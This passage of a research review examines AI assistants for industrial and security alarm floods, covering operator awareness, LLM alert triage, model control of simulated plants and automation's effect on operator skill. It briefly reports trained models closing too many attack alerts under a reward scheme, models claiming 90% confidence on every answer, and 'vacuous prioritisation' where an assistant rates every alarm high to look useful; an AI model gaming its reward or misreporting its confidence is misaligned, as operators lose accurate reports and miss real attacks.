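This makes an old glance weak evidence that the operator knows the current reading. Suppose a reading changes enough to matter once every ten minutes on average, at random times. The probability that the operator's last view is still correct falls below 97% after about 18 seconds. For the stopped rotor, an assistant relying on a glance could omit the detail for only about 18 seconds after it, even if operators always understood what they looked at.

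People can look at something without understanding it. *Will You Be Aware?* (Qu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well gaze indicates awareness. People performed chest compressions on a mannequin while a headset displayed guidance on depth and speed. The mannequin then began to bleed or vomit, or a virtual ambulance arrived, and the researchers recorded whether participants noticed and understood these events. People with better awareness made larger and faster eye movements and spent less time looking at the headset's graphics.

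A model trained on these eye movements correctly classified the awareness of people outside its training data 83.0% of the time. That is promising with data from only 30 participants, but it is far below 97%. The model also estimated general awareness of an incident, which is easier than determining whether someone knows which of four rotors has stopped. If an assistant could be 83% sure that someone knew such a detail, and the time saved by omitting it had a value of 3, it should omit the detail only when the harm from a misunderstanding would be less than about 18 on the same scale.

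Gaze may be more useful for checking what happens after an alert. In *RelEYEance*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used eye tracking in a drone-monitoring task to assess how much people relied on an AI assistant. They argue that task results alone can fail to show whether users properly verified the assistant's messages. If an operator hears "battery low" and looks only at drone 1 when drone 3 is failing, the assistant has a reason to repeat the alert in full.

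Clicks and other actions are stronger evidence of understanding when they are specific to the fault. An operator who starts the standby pump almost certainly knows that the main pump has stopped. Pressing a key to acknowledge an alarm is much weaker evidence, since operators in an alarm flood may press it only to stop the noise. Even a correct click is evidence only of what the person understood at that moment. In the drone experiment, participants' clicks often did not match what they reported after the scene.

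People can forget part of a briefing almost immediately. Participants marked their expectations right after each briefing, before the scene began, and their answers showed that they remembered it in 93.6% of trials with the shorter briefings and 88.0% with the longer ones. An operator who heard a detail 20 minutes ago, with 100 alarms since, may well remember less. An assistant should therefore lower its estimate of q as time passes and alarms accumulate. This is a problem in a flood of alarms, because saving time becomes more valuable just as the operator's memory becomes less reliable.

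**Shift changes.** An awareness model has to track the individual operator rather than the console. If a new operator takes over at 6 pm and the assistant still uses the previous operator's history, it may omit details the new operator doesn't know. The assistant should return to full alerts at every handover and shorten them only as it gathers evidence about the new operator. A written handover note can raise q only if the new operator has read it.

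Control rooms often have more than one person listening. If two operators each have an independent 97% chance of knowing the detail an alert leaves out, the chance that both know it is about 94%. The assistant should therefore word a shared alert for the person who knows least, unless it is certain who will act.

### Do people read an AI's messages more literally?

People may put less effort into interpreting a message if they think it came from a machine. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, gave 40 people a version of the coloured-shapes game used to test RSA. Participants received a one-word message that fitted two objects, then divided 100 points between the possible answers.

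Participants who believed the messages came from ChatGPT gave the intended object 60.4 points on average, where about 50 would mean guessing between the two objects. In an earlier experiment with the same game, people gave it 70.8 points when they thought the sender was an adult and 56.8 when they thought it was a four-year-old. Yet the ChatGPT group rated ChatGPT's ability to work out the clearest word at 4.05 out of 5. Mayn and colleagues suggest that people may have thought ChatGPT could choose a helpful message but did not expect it to.

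The drone experiment appears to conflict with this result, but working out which battery is low is easier than reasoning about words the sender did not use. The drone participants also believed that a mission control team had given them and the assistant the same briefing, so they had a reason to expect short alerts to make sense. Mayn and colleagues cite a study in which people took a computer's point of view less readily than a person's until the researchers presented the computer as a partner with a shared goal. Control-room training could do something similar by telling operators when the assistant shortens alerts and what information it relies on.

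Surprising alerts need particular care. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), a review of research on how people adapt to whoever they are talking to, describes an experiment that recorded people's brain activity as they read sentences attributed to a human or a language model. The responses suggested that readers expected more implausible content from the language model and corrected its errors more readily. An operator who treated alerts the same way might mistake a true but unexpected one, such as "outlet valve closed" at Milford Haven, for an error and mentally correct it. An alert that included the evidence, such as "outlet valve shows open, but level rising and no flow out", would be harder to dismiss.

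People also learn from a speaker's mistakes. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which people built structures from coloured blocks using two speakers' written instructions. Both speakers sometimes left out the colour or number of blocks. One did so only when the builder could infer it from the previous step. With the other, the natural guess was wrong for eight of 12 short instructions. Builders were less confident about the misleading speaker's short instructions, but they remained more confident about her full ones. *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (Mayn, 2026) reports that builders' confidence fell during the game with the misleading speaker and rose with the helpful one, although some people did not adapt at all.

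A bad omission can therefore make later short alerts less useful, and the assistant should include this in L. Suppose one misleading alert about a rotor makes the operator double-check the next 20 short alerts, which wastes the 3 units of time each would have saved. That adds 60 to the original loss of 100 and raises the confidence needed from 97% to about 98%. After such a mistake, the assistant should go back to full alerts for a while, since people in the block game continued to trust those.

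## How well do language models handle floods?

When alerts pile up, a language model can judge them one by one and close the harmless ones, summarise them for the operator, or correct the underlying fault so that fewer alerts need a person. AlertGuardian, the cloud system described earlier, does some of the first two jobs. Researchers have tested models on the first job most often, mainly in computer security, where analysts sort large numbers of alerts into attacks and false alarms.

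### Judging single alerts

A model needs enough evidence to judge an alert. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) invented a vague alert about a web server, "Suspicious behaviour", and paired it with two half-hour sets of server logs from a research dataset. One set covered a staged attack, and the other covered a period when nothing was wrong.

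Each of four models first received only the alert and a brief summary of the logs, with counts of events and the most frequent warnings and addresses. None of them identified the attack in 100 attempts, although three of the four mostly answered "uncertain" rather than "benign". The researchers then put the same models into a structured workflow:

1. The model picks up to four ready-made searches of the logs, adds keywords for a text search, and may write one search of its own.
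2. Ordinary software runs the searches.
3. The model summarises the results.
4. The model gives a verdict or asks for one more round of searching.

| Model | Attack called malicious, summary only | Attack called malicious, workflow | Quiet period called benign, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 85% |

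GPT-5-mini called the quiet period "uncertain" every time, so it would not have closed any false alarms. But its answers perfectly separated the quiet period from the attack, so an assistant could have used them to rank the attack first. A model may therefore be useful for ranking alerts even if it can't be used to close them.

The 100 runs repeated the same two half-hours, so they measure how consistent the models were but not how they would do on other attacks. The models are also old, and this version of Claude dates from March 2024.

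Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They used 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded network activity, of which 225 were related to an attack. The researchers let GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, search the records itself, and tried five common ways of organising its work, from a single quick pass to several rounds of self-checking. Every method wrongly closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the quick pass did best.

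Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. One method closed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. Self-checking also introduced more errors than it fixed. One method corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

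Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which one copy of the model gathers evidence and reaches a verdict, a second challenges that verdict without seeing the first's reasoning, and a third makes the final decision. AIDA may close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the alert is harmless or has searched thoroughly. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed about 230 alerts to analysts, of which 218 were real.

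Most of the improvement probably came from better searching rather than from the argument between copies. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first copy working alone did almost as well as the full system while processing less than a fifth as much text, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The test was also narrow. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of web scanning, and the researchers had tuned AIDA on other alerts from the same scenario. In a second scenario, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

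The choice of model matters even with a good procedure. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, matched GPT-4.1 on the subset. Gemma 4 31B caught every attack, but more than a third of the alerts it passed on were false. Llama 3.1 8B, an older model, missed over 90% of the attacks.

### Letting a model close alerts

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested newer models, including Google's Gemini 4, on a simulated company network. Other software first combined weak signals into alerts, and a model then decided which alerts analysts should see. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms. But of the 39 attacks the software detected, the models removed between 12 and 17 from the analysts' queue by closing every alert about them.

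Fixed rules made it much safer to let a model close alerts. In Canale's recommended design, high-risk alerts go straight to analysts, and the model may close any other alert only if it reports at least 90% confidence. Over three simulated runs, the detection software caught 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those would have reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 passed all of the other 25 on to analysts and cut false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8. In three new runs, it failed to pass on four attacks.

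The model's results also depend heavily on the software that prepares its alerts. In one run, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks when the software combined signals simply, and 67% when it also linked them through shared people and machines, with the same number of false alarms. For types of attack that nobody had considered when tuning the rules, the whole system found only 14 of 81, and a better language model can't recover attacks that never raised an alert.

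Training a model to sort alerts can make it too willing to close them. Canale rewarded a small model with 1 point for closing a false alarm and 0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst, and took away 1 point for closing an attack. Sending a false alarm to an analyst scored 0. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, the average scores are

closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

sending to an analyst: 0.5 × p

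This reward favours closing any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack. The model closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack before training, and between 43% and 86% after each of the six training runs. Canale thinks the reward may have caused the increase but could not test this directly.

With a penalty of L points for closing an alert that is an attack, the threshold becomes 1 / (L + 1.5). Making the model close only alerts with less than a 1% chance of being an attack would therefore require a penalty of 98.5 points. In practice, the penalty may not shift the threshold as the formula predicts. Canale tried 5 points, which should have lowered the threshold to about 15%, and got mixed results. The confidence rule has a similar weakness, because every model Canale trained reported 90% confidence in every answer.

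A busy web service receives too many requests for a large model to read them all, so a faster model may screen them and pass on only the doubtful ones. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested such screens on families of attack left out of the training data. One screen assigned a probability of attack below 5% to between 37% and 60% of the attacks in an unfamiliar family. When its training included that family, it passed on nearly all of them. Two commercial models passed on at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family, though they may have been trained on these attacks.

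The slower model can also be flooded. Kisielewicz and colleagues altered harmless requests to make them look unusual, and one of the commercial screens passed on 97% of them. The queue for the slower model therefore needs a ranking too.

### Sending guards to alarms

A physical security control room has to decide which guard to send to each alarm. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Evaluating LLM Adaptation Strategies in Physical Security Operations*, Lindberg and Christiansson (2026) compared a language model with fixed rules in a simulation of central Gothenburg, Sweden. Each of the three main scenarios had 100 alarms and 30 guards, and many alarms needed a guard with particular keys.

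The fixed rules got guards to alarms fastest and cost least. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, did worst when it had only written instructions and the alarms came in clusters: up to 26.62% of its orders were impossible, such as sending a guard who was already busy. Adding worked examples to the instructions cut the overall failure rate to 1.82%.

The result is unsurprising, since ordinary software can perfectly calculate which free guard with the right keys is nearest. The simulation's clock also compensated for the time the model took to answer, so the comparison may overstate the model's performance. A language model is more useful when the evidence is written in ordinary sentences. In the same thesis, models answered guards' questions about buildings, and they did best when software first selected the right building's description.

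### Summarising a flood for the operator

There is much less evidence about summaries in control rooms. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant based on GPT-4o that read 31 live measurements from equipment built to imitate a small reactor. When the output power was zero despite a measured voltage and current, the assistant correctly explained that the control rod was fully inserted and nothing had broken. This is a useful example of combining readings, but it doesn't test the assistant in an alarm flood or show whether it helped operators work better.

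*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned assistant for the people who run part of the ALICE particle detector at CERN. Operators have not yet tried it. In the design, a separate classifier, trained on past incidents, labels each incident as information, a warning or critical. The language model uses the label to order and phrase its advice but cannot change the label. At first the assistant would only read data. Later it could propose a few approved commands, which would run only after an operator confirmed them and ordinary software checked that they were safe.

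Keeping the severity label away from the language model guards against vacuous prioritisation, in which an assistant labels every alarm "high priority" and so appears to rank them without helping the operator choose. The term comes from *Alarm Prioritization*, a web page on AI support for plant operators, which warns designers about this failure but gives no figures on how often models do it.

A careless test could reward this behaviour. Suppose 5 of 100 alarms are urgent. An assistant that rates all 100 "high" scores 100% for urgent alarms found, but its AUC is only 0.5 because it rates urgent and ordinary alarms the same. A fair test should check how the assistant orders alarms as well as which ones it misses. It should also ask for a reason for each high rating that the operator can check, such as "the drum will overflow in eight minutes".

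### Can the answer arrive in time?

Mermer and colleagues want 95% of answers within a few seconds. The table shows how many items some of the systems above could handle in ten minutes, processing them one at a time. It also includes *HydroJEV* (2026), which used a fast model to identify the causes of anomalies in a simulated water network. For comparison, alarms at Milford Haven arrived at a rate of 250 per ten minutes.

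| System | Seconds per item | Items in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| HydroJEV | 1.2 | 500 |
| Gemini 4 in Canale's simulation | 6.1 | 98 |
| AIDA with GPT-4.1 | 12.7 | 47 |

HydroJEV was as accurate as expert-written rules, and 20 to 40 times faster than the leading language models. But it detected few of the cyberattacks that concealed their effects, and the paper recommends accepting a "harmless" verdict only if an independent check confirms it.

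Running several copies of a slow model side by side increases the number of alerts it can handle. The number of copies needed is

seconds per alert / seconds between alerts

At the Milford Haven rate, AIDA would need 12.7 / 2.4, or about 5.3, copies to keep up, so six could handle the load. But each answer would still take nearly 13 seconds, and about five more alarms would arrive in that time.

Hildebrandt (2026) discusses this problem for nuclear power plants in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*. A language model works from a snapshot of the plant and misses changes that occur while it is writing, so even a well-reasoned answer can be wrong by the time it is finished. Hildebrandt suggests timestamping the data behind each answer, cancelling answers that new events have made obsolete, and warning the operator when an answer may be out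 of date. Several models in one conversation can also produce too much text, because each tends to reply at length to every message. Hildebrandt suggests letting a model stay silent when it has nothing to add. These proposals draw on research into teams and conversation, and the paper does not test them experimentally.

Merging alarms before they reach the model saves more time than running extra copies of it. If simple rules turned 250 alarms into 12 groups, one copy of AIDA could process them in about two and a half minutes. That would still be too slow for alert B in the earlier scheduling example, which must reach the operator within a minute. An assistant should show such an alert immediately and add the explanation when it is ready.

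### Acting on the cause

An assistant that corrects a fault early can prevent many later alarms. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) gave a language model limited control of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers use to compare control methods. The main tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, with no special training for the task.

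The model received a report when a new alarm sounded and at regular checks every two hours. It listed the active alarms, the distance to each safety limit, the time left before the plant would reach that limit, and any measurements that disagreed with one another. The model then chose a diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action:

- change one of nine control targets, such as a level or a flow, within set bounds;
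- switch on one of two protective control systems that engineers had already designed;
- run one of four approved procedures, such as cutting production by 25%;
- do nothing;
- shut the plant down in an orderly way.

The model could not move a valve directly. A separate checker compared each proposed action with fixed limits. For changes to control targets and protective systems, it also simulated the next six hours. If the action looked likely to cause a shutdown that doing nothing would avoid, the checker rejected it and let the model try once more.

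Alhazmi ran 13 situations three times each, with different measurement noise each time, which gave 39 episodes of 48 simulated hours each. Basic control alone kept the plant within its limits in 24 episodes. In the other 15, the reactor pressure rose until the safety system shut the plant down. With the model, the plant stayed within its limits in all 39.

In one dangerous episode, the mixture of raw materials drifted and a pressure alarm sounded after 2.9 hours. The model switched on the protective system that corrects the mixture, then cut production and adjusted the reactor level. The plant ran for the full 48 hours, whereas under basic control it shut down after about six hours.

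A scripted table of generic rules kept the plant within its limits just as well. For example, it cut production when the pressure became critical and switched on the protective systems when alarms persisted. The plant's own advanced control, which always has those systems on, also succeeded in all 39 episodes. The dangerous situations were therefore fairly easy to handle for any controller that could switch on the right equipment.

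The model's advantage was in finding the cause, which it named correctly in all 15 dangerous episodes, while the rule table did so in only 2. This could help an operator who has to arrange a repair, but the comparison favours the model in two ways. The rules reacted to alarm limits and made no real attempt at a diagnosis. An episode also counted as correct if the model gave the right answer in any of up to 12 attempts. Random guessing among 12 options would find a single right answer within 12 attempts about 65% of the time. The model did much better than that, but an operator reading its first diagnosis would not know whether a later one would replace it. Accuracy was lower when Alhazmi scored only the final diagnosis.

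Across the four model configurations, three of 156 episodes ended in a shutdown:

- Claude Sonnet 5, set to do less reasoning, mistook a problem with the raw materials for a sticking valve.
- GLM-5.2 intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and drained a vessel.
- GLM-5.2 found the right cause in another episode, changed its diagnosis to a wrong one and acted on that.

Models acted in 42 of the 60 episodes that required no action, and 41 of those interventions did no harm. In a real plant, though, the operator would have to notice and understand each change.

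### What the model never sees

In an alarm flood, Alhazmi's report can exceed its fixed size limit. Software then shortens it in a set order of priority, so the model, like an operator, depends on somebody else's ranking.

Alhazmi also found that leaving one detail out of a report can keep the model from acting. In three episodes, the plant had a new target for the composition of its product and was missing it by 13.6 percentage points. The report listed the target and the measurement but not the gap between them, and the model did nothing. When Alhazmi added the gap, the model acted in all three episodes and reduced the error to 0.2 points. A model would be even more likely to miss an alarm that the software cut from the report altogether.

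The ranking and the language model work in series, much like the alarm and the operator in Sorkin and Woods's model. Suppose the most informative alarm stays in the report in 80% of floods, and the language model finds the cause in 95% of those cases. If it can't find the cause without that alarm, it succeeds in 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of floods. Even a perfect language model would reach only 80%. The main results do not show how well the models did with shortened reports, so the size of this effect is unknown. The software could reduce the risk by letting the model request omitted alarms, as an operator can recall suppressed ones.

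### How much does the checker matter?

Alhazmi repeated the 39 episodes without the checker, and the model still kept the plant within its limits every time. In the original run, the checker had rejected only three proposals, all at or just beyond a fixed limit. The good results therefore came from the model's choices and the short list of permitted actions. The checker may still be needed, because 39 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

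Weaker models seem to need more checking. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a plant with a reactor, a distillation column, 22 alarms and spare pumps that an assistant could start. They tested 20 scenarios, some with two or three faults at once. Without an assistant, the plant stopped in 18 of them. Three small models, with some form of checking, reduced this to between five and eight.

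With Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, the type of check made a large difference.

| Check on Llama 3.2 3B's actions | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| A language model as judge | 15 |
| Fixed rules about permitted actions | 7 |

The language-model judge did slightly worse than no check, but the difference was only two stops and could easily be chance. AIDA's separate judge helped, so whether a model judge helps probably depends on how good the model is and what evidence it has. Fixed rules are a safer default where engineers can write them.

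No checker can help if the assistant has no useful action to take. In four scenarios where the condenser lost its cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant running. An assistant should recognise such a case early and tell the operator, who may be able to take actions that the assistant cannot.

Both studies measured whether the plant kept running, not how many alarms reached a person. An assistant that corrects a fault early would probably prevent some alarms, but neither study shows how many.

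### What the simulations leave open

Alhazmi added measurement noise but no sensor faults. The report flagged measurements that disagreed, which might have drawn attention to the false valve position at Milford Haven, but the model could also have trusted the valve signal and acted on it. The forecasts used to check actions can also be wrong. Alhazmi's forecast did not include the actual disturbance, and in some failures it predicted that an action would be safe, but the action later contributed to a shutdown. Vyas and Mercangöz tested their simulation-based check with an exact copy of the simulated plant, which would not be available for a real plant.

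Alhazmi's test covered only dangerous situations that engineers had already designed equipment to handle. A broken pipe or a fire would need a response that is not on the test's list of responses. The security studies suggest that performance can fall sharply in unfamiliar cases. Canale's system, for example, found only 14 of 81 attacks of new types.

Alhazmi's simulation allowed three minutes for each decision and at least 15 minutes between calls to the model. At that pace, an assistant could have acted several times in the five hours before the Milford Haven explosion, but at most once in the last 11 minutes.

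Neither study compared the models with human operators or tested handing control to one. An operator who takes over needs to know what the assistant has changed, what fault it has diagnosed and how much time is left, and may have lost track of the plant while the assistant was in charge. Alhazmi's list of actions does not include calling for help. The list of diagnoses includes "unknown", but the scoring always counts it as wrong, so a model gets no credit for recognising that it does not understand the fault.

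## What does the operator lose when a machine does the sorting?

The more reliable an assistant is at sorting alarms, the less practice operators have had at finding the cause themselves when it fails. Suppose each operator in a control room handles ten upsets a year. If the assistant finds the cause correctly in 90% of them, each operator has to find it alone about once a year. At 99%, that happens about once in ten years. The upsets the assistant can't sort are also likely to be the hard ones.

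### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) set out this problem for industrial plants, long before anyone proposed language models for control rooms. Her argument has five steps:

1. Designers see the operator as unreliable, so they automate as much of the job as they can.
2. They cannot automate everything. The operator keeps whatever is left, which Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes her as calling "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little support.
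3. What is left usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over if it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and mental skill to diagnose the fault.
4. Skills fade without use. An experienced operator changes a setting with few actions, and the plant moves smoothly to its new level. With an inexperienced operator, it swings around the target. Years of only watching can turn the first operator into something like the second.
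5. Automation that removes the easy parts of a job can therefore make the hard parts harder.

Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling. They may not have that time when many alerts arrive at once.

Operators learn from sorting alarms, even though the task looks easy. They see a stopped pump followed by low flow, low pressure and a hot furnace many times, and so learn how that fault spreads and how quickly. An operator who has only seen those alarms merged into one alert may not notice when the furnace heats up too soon.

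If the argument is right, operators are likely to make two kinds of error. They may miss a fault because the assistant did not flag it (excessive reliance), or follow a wrong recommendation (excessive compliance). The stuck fuel valve described earlier could lead to both, if the operator starts the standby pump as advised and never looks at the valve.

### A simulated formaldehyde plant

A research programme involving universities in Turin and Dublin has tested several kinds of help on people running a simulated plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the design. The plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and has 80 alarms. The researchers divided 92 volunteers into four equal groups:

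- Group 1 saw every alarm in white and looked up what to do in a paper manual.
- Group 2 used the same manual, but the alarms were red, orange or yellow according to priority.
- Group 3 had coloured alarms and read the procedures on a screen.
- Group 4 had everything group 3 had, plus an AI assistant.

The assistant in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* sorts alarms and also tells the operator what to do. It detects a fault with the conflict measure described earlier, forecasts the next ten minutes and lists the steps with the best expected outcome. A second program, trained by trial and error, suggests exact settings, which the assistant uses only if they fall within the range its forecast supports.

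All participants worked through three scenarios in the same order. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. The third was an alarm flood in which a cooling fault needed a repair out in the plant, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute.

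Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, with a few doctoral students and professors. None were professional operators, and they had 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant. The experiments can therefore show how an assistant affects beginners, but not whether experienced operators lose their skills over the years. The researchers also did not arrange for the assistant to fail, so the results only cover its effects while it is working.

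### Prioritised alarms helped in the flood

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared the simulator logs of 87 participants. Colouring the alarms by priority made little difference in the first two scenarios. In the alarm flood scenario, the group with coloured alarms failed less often than the group without them (p = 0.034). Both groups had about the same number of alarms, so the benefit came from showing priority rather than from hiding alarms.

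This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it was one of 31 comparisons between these two groups, and one or two of those would probably have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The participants' opinions add little, because although group 1 rated its help in telling priorities apart much lower than the other groups did, it had no such help to rate.

The researchers also fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success.

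| Scenario and model | White alarms, paper | Coloured alarms, paper | Coloured alarms, screen | Coloured alarms, screen and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fault, Bayesian network | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Nitrogen supply fault, Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Alarm flood, Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Alarm flood, logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

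In the flood, the Bayesian network ranks coloured alarms with a paper manual first, while the regression ranks the AI group first. The models use the same data, so at least one ranking is wrong. The regression uses a single coefficient for the group number, which assumes that each extra tool changes the odds of success by the same factor. This pushes its estimates towards a steady rise from group 1 to group 4, even if there isn't one. The Bayesian network treats the groups as separate categories, so it is probably the better guide here. But the paper manual (52%) may not have been better than the AI (31%). Each group had just over 20 people, so the margin of error on that gap is about 28 percentage points.

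### What the AI assistant changed

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* compares participants who had the AI assistant with those who had only the on-screen procedures. In the first two scenarios, the AI group took manual control much sooner, after an average of 107 seconds rather than 276 in the first and 63 rather than 267 in the second. The AI group also had fewer logged alarms in both scenarios, probably because early action kept the fault from spreading. The share of people who failed outright did not differ measurably between the groups in either scenario.

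None of this clearly carried over to the flood. People with the AI acknowledged more alarms, but the logs showed no other significant difference from group 3. One measure gives weak evidence of harm. *Managing the unexpected* defines "response time", for the flood only, as how long the participant kept the reactor under control before its temperature shot up. The average was 680 seconds with the AI and 788 without it. If both papers used that definition, the AI group lost control sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

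Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that people with the AI became less accurate in the alarm flood and felt a heavier workload than in the second scenario. The reactor needed constant, abrupt adjustments, and participants struggled to follow the suggested settings precisely while also dealing with alarms. Tiredness may have contributed, because the flood always came last.

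*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes participants who did not notice an AI suggestion at first, or who skipped a crucial step while following one. Others tried to follow the AI and the on-screen procedure together, thought the two conflicted and gave up on the AI. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none of them did.

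### Did awareness really fall?

The programme's best-known finding is that AI support improved performance and cut workload but may have reduced situation awareness. People with the AI were faster in the two easier scenarios, but the evidence for lower workload is weaker. Participants rated six kinds of demand, including mental demand, time pressure and effort, and the overall score did not differ significantly between people with and without the AI. Of the six ratings, only frustration was clearly lower with the AI. Heart rates were also slightly lower, but that result was borderline.

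The researchers measured awareness in two ways. After each scenario, participants rated their own grasp of the situation, and the AI made no significant difference to these ratings. During each scenario, a researcher also asked three questions and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The AI group scored significantly lower on these questions.

*Lessons Learnt* reveals a flaw in that comparison, because the two groups answered different questions. Participants without the AI had to say which alarm they should check first and why, while the AI group had to say what the assistant's suggestion was about. The AI group could also get the first question as early as the second minute, compared with about the sixth for many others. Whoever scored the answers must also have known which group each participant was in.

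The flaw probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The third question, which asked what would change in the plant after the participant's action, had the same wording for everyone. The papers label the questions differently, but the AI group appears to have scored lower on that one too.

Later papers don't settle the matter. Abbas and colleagues report lower awareness with the AI in their results, but higher awareness in their abstract and conclusion. They drew on the same experiment, so their findings would not be an independent replication even if they were consistent. They also found that people who kept closer to the AI's suggested settings tended to answer the awareness questions better. Simple over-reliance would produce the opposite, though people who understood the plant may just have found the advice easier to follow.

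A fall in awareness is therefore plausible but not established.

### Which behaviour predicted a correct response?

Amazu and colleagues also used the logs to predict whether a participant would succeed. Their Bayesian network classified 89.5% of cases correctly, compared with about 72% for always predicting success. It identified 78% of the failures.

The scenario and the number of alarms were the strongest predictors. More alarms went with more failures, partly because a bad response sets off more alarms. Longer response times predicted success in the regression, but this is partly circular, since response time in the flood measured how long the participant held on to the reactor.

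People who opened more of the detailed plant diagrams were less likely to fail, after the regression controlled for the other measures. They may have been checking the plant for themselves, although Amazu and colleagues had suggested that opening many diagrams might be a sign of poor awareness. The logs show only an association, and people who understood the plant better may have known which diagrams to open.

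In both models, reaction time did not predict who succeeded in these scenarios, even though faster reactions were among the AI's largest benefits. A quick first action may still limit damage.

When the researchers added the questionnaires to their model, participants' ratings of their own awareness became a strong predictor of success. The question-based awareness score, which fell with the AI, did not enter the model. However, participants rated themselves after each scenario, so a failure such as overheating the reactor would probably have lowered their ratings.

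### Eighteen experiments on degrees of automation

The formaldehyde results resemble those from other kinds of work. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the data from 18 experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises as a machine takes on later stages of a task (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) and as it does more of the work within a stage.

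With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and had less work. But they also understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These drawbacks were most likely when a system went from analysing information to choosing actions.

Ranking and merging alarms mostly count as analysis, and recommending a valve setting counts as choosing an action. Suppression is harder to classify, because an assistant that hides a low-flow alarm has analysed it but has also, in effect, decided that the operator need not act. By this reasoning, suppression should carry more risk than ranking, even if both make the screen easier to read.

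Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so a trade-off found in one may not appear in the other. The 2000 experiment, in which experienced nuclear crews could get their information elsewhere, gives their argument some support. But an operator who has worked with an assistant from the first day might not know where else to look.

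### Which remedies have evidence?

An assistant can support its ranking with readings, such as "level 80%, rising 2.5% a minute". There is little evidence that this protects the operator's awareness. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants who found the AI easier to understand tended to have better awareness, but the experiment had no comparison group without explanations. Giving reasons can also make a wrong ranking more convincing, so the assistant should cite readings that the operator can check on another display.

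The case for keeping **a fixed overview** is somewhat better. When the message list filled up in the 2000 experiment, operators turned to the fixed tiles and plant diagrams. The link between opening diagrams and success in the formaldehyde plant also supports keeping an overview. An overview can also help the operator notice something the assistant has not flagged, such as a column that is filling but not emptying. However, neither experiment compared an assistant with an overview to the same assistant without one.

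*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) used a simulated weapons task to test leaving part of a decision to the operator. When the computer found and identified the target but the pilot decided whether to fire, pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did with full automation, and their tracking was better than when they did everything by hand. These results support sharing the decision, but the task had a single, clear decision to leave to the pilot, while diagnosing a plant fault takes many smaller ones.

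For control rooms, Amazu and colleagues recommend that the AI delay its suggestions so that operators try their own judgement first, but they did not test this. The delay would suit a slow fault on a quiet shift, when the operator could name a likely cause before seeing the assistant's. During a flood of alerts, it could take up time the operator needs, and the assistant should never hold back an alert with a four-minute deadline while the operator guesses at the cause.

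**Drills without the assistant** address the loss of skill most directly. One simulated upset a month would give each operator 12 a year, more than the ten that operators in the opening example faced without an assistant. Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use supports regular practice, and she argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. But she noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Drills should therefore teach general ways of finding a cause, and some should start halfway through an upset, when the assistant stops and the operator must work out what it has hidden. None of the experiments here measured how often operators need such drills.

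### Is lower awareness acceptable if the results are better?

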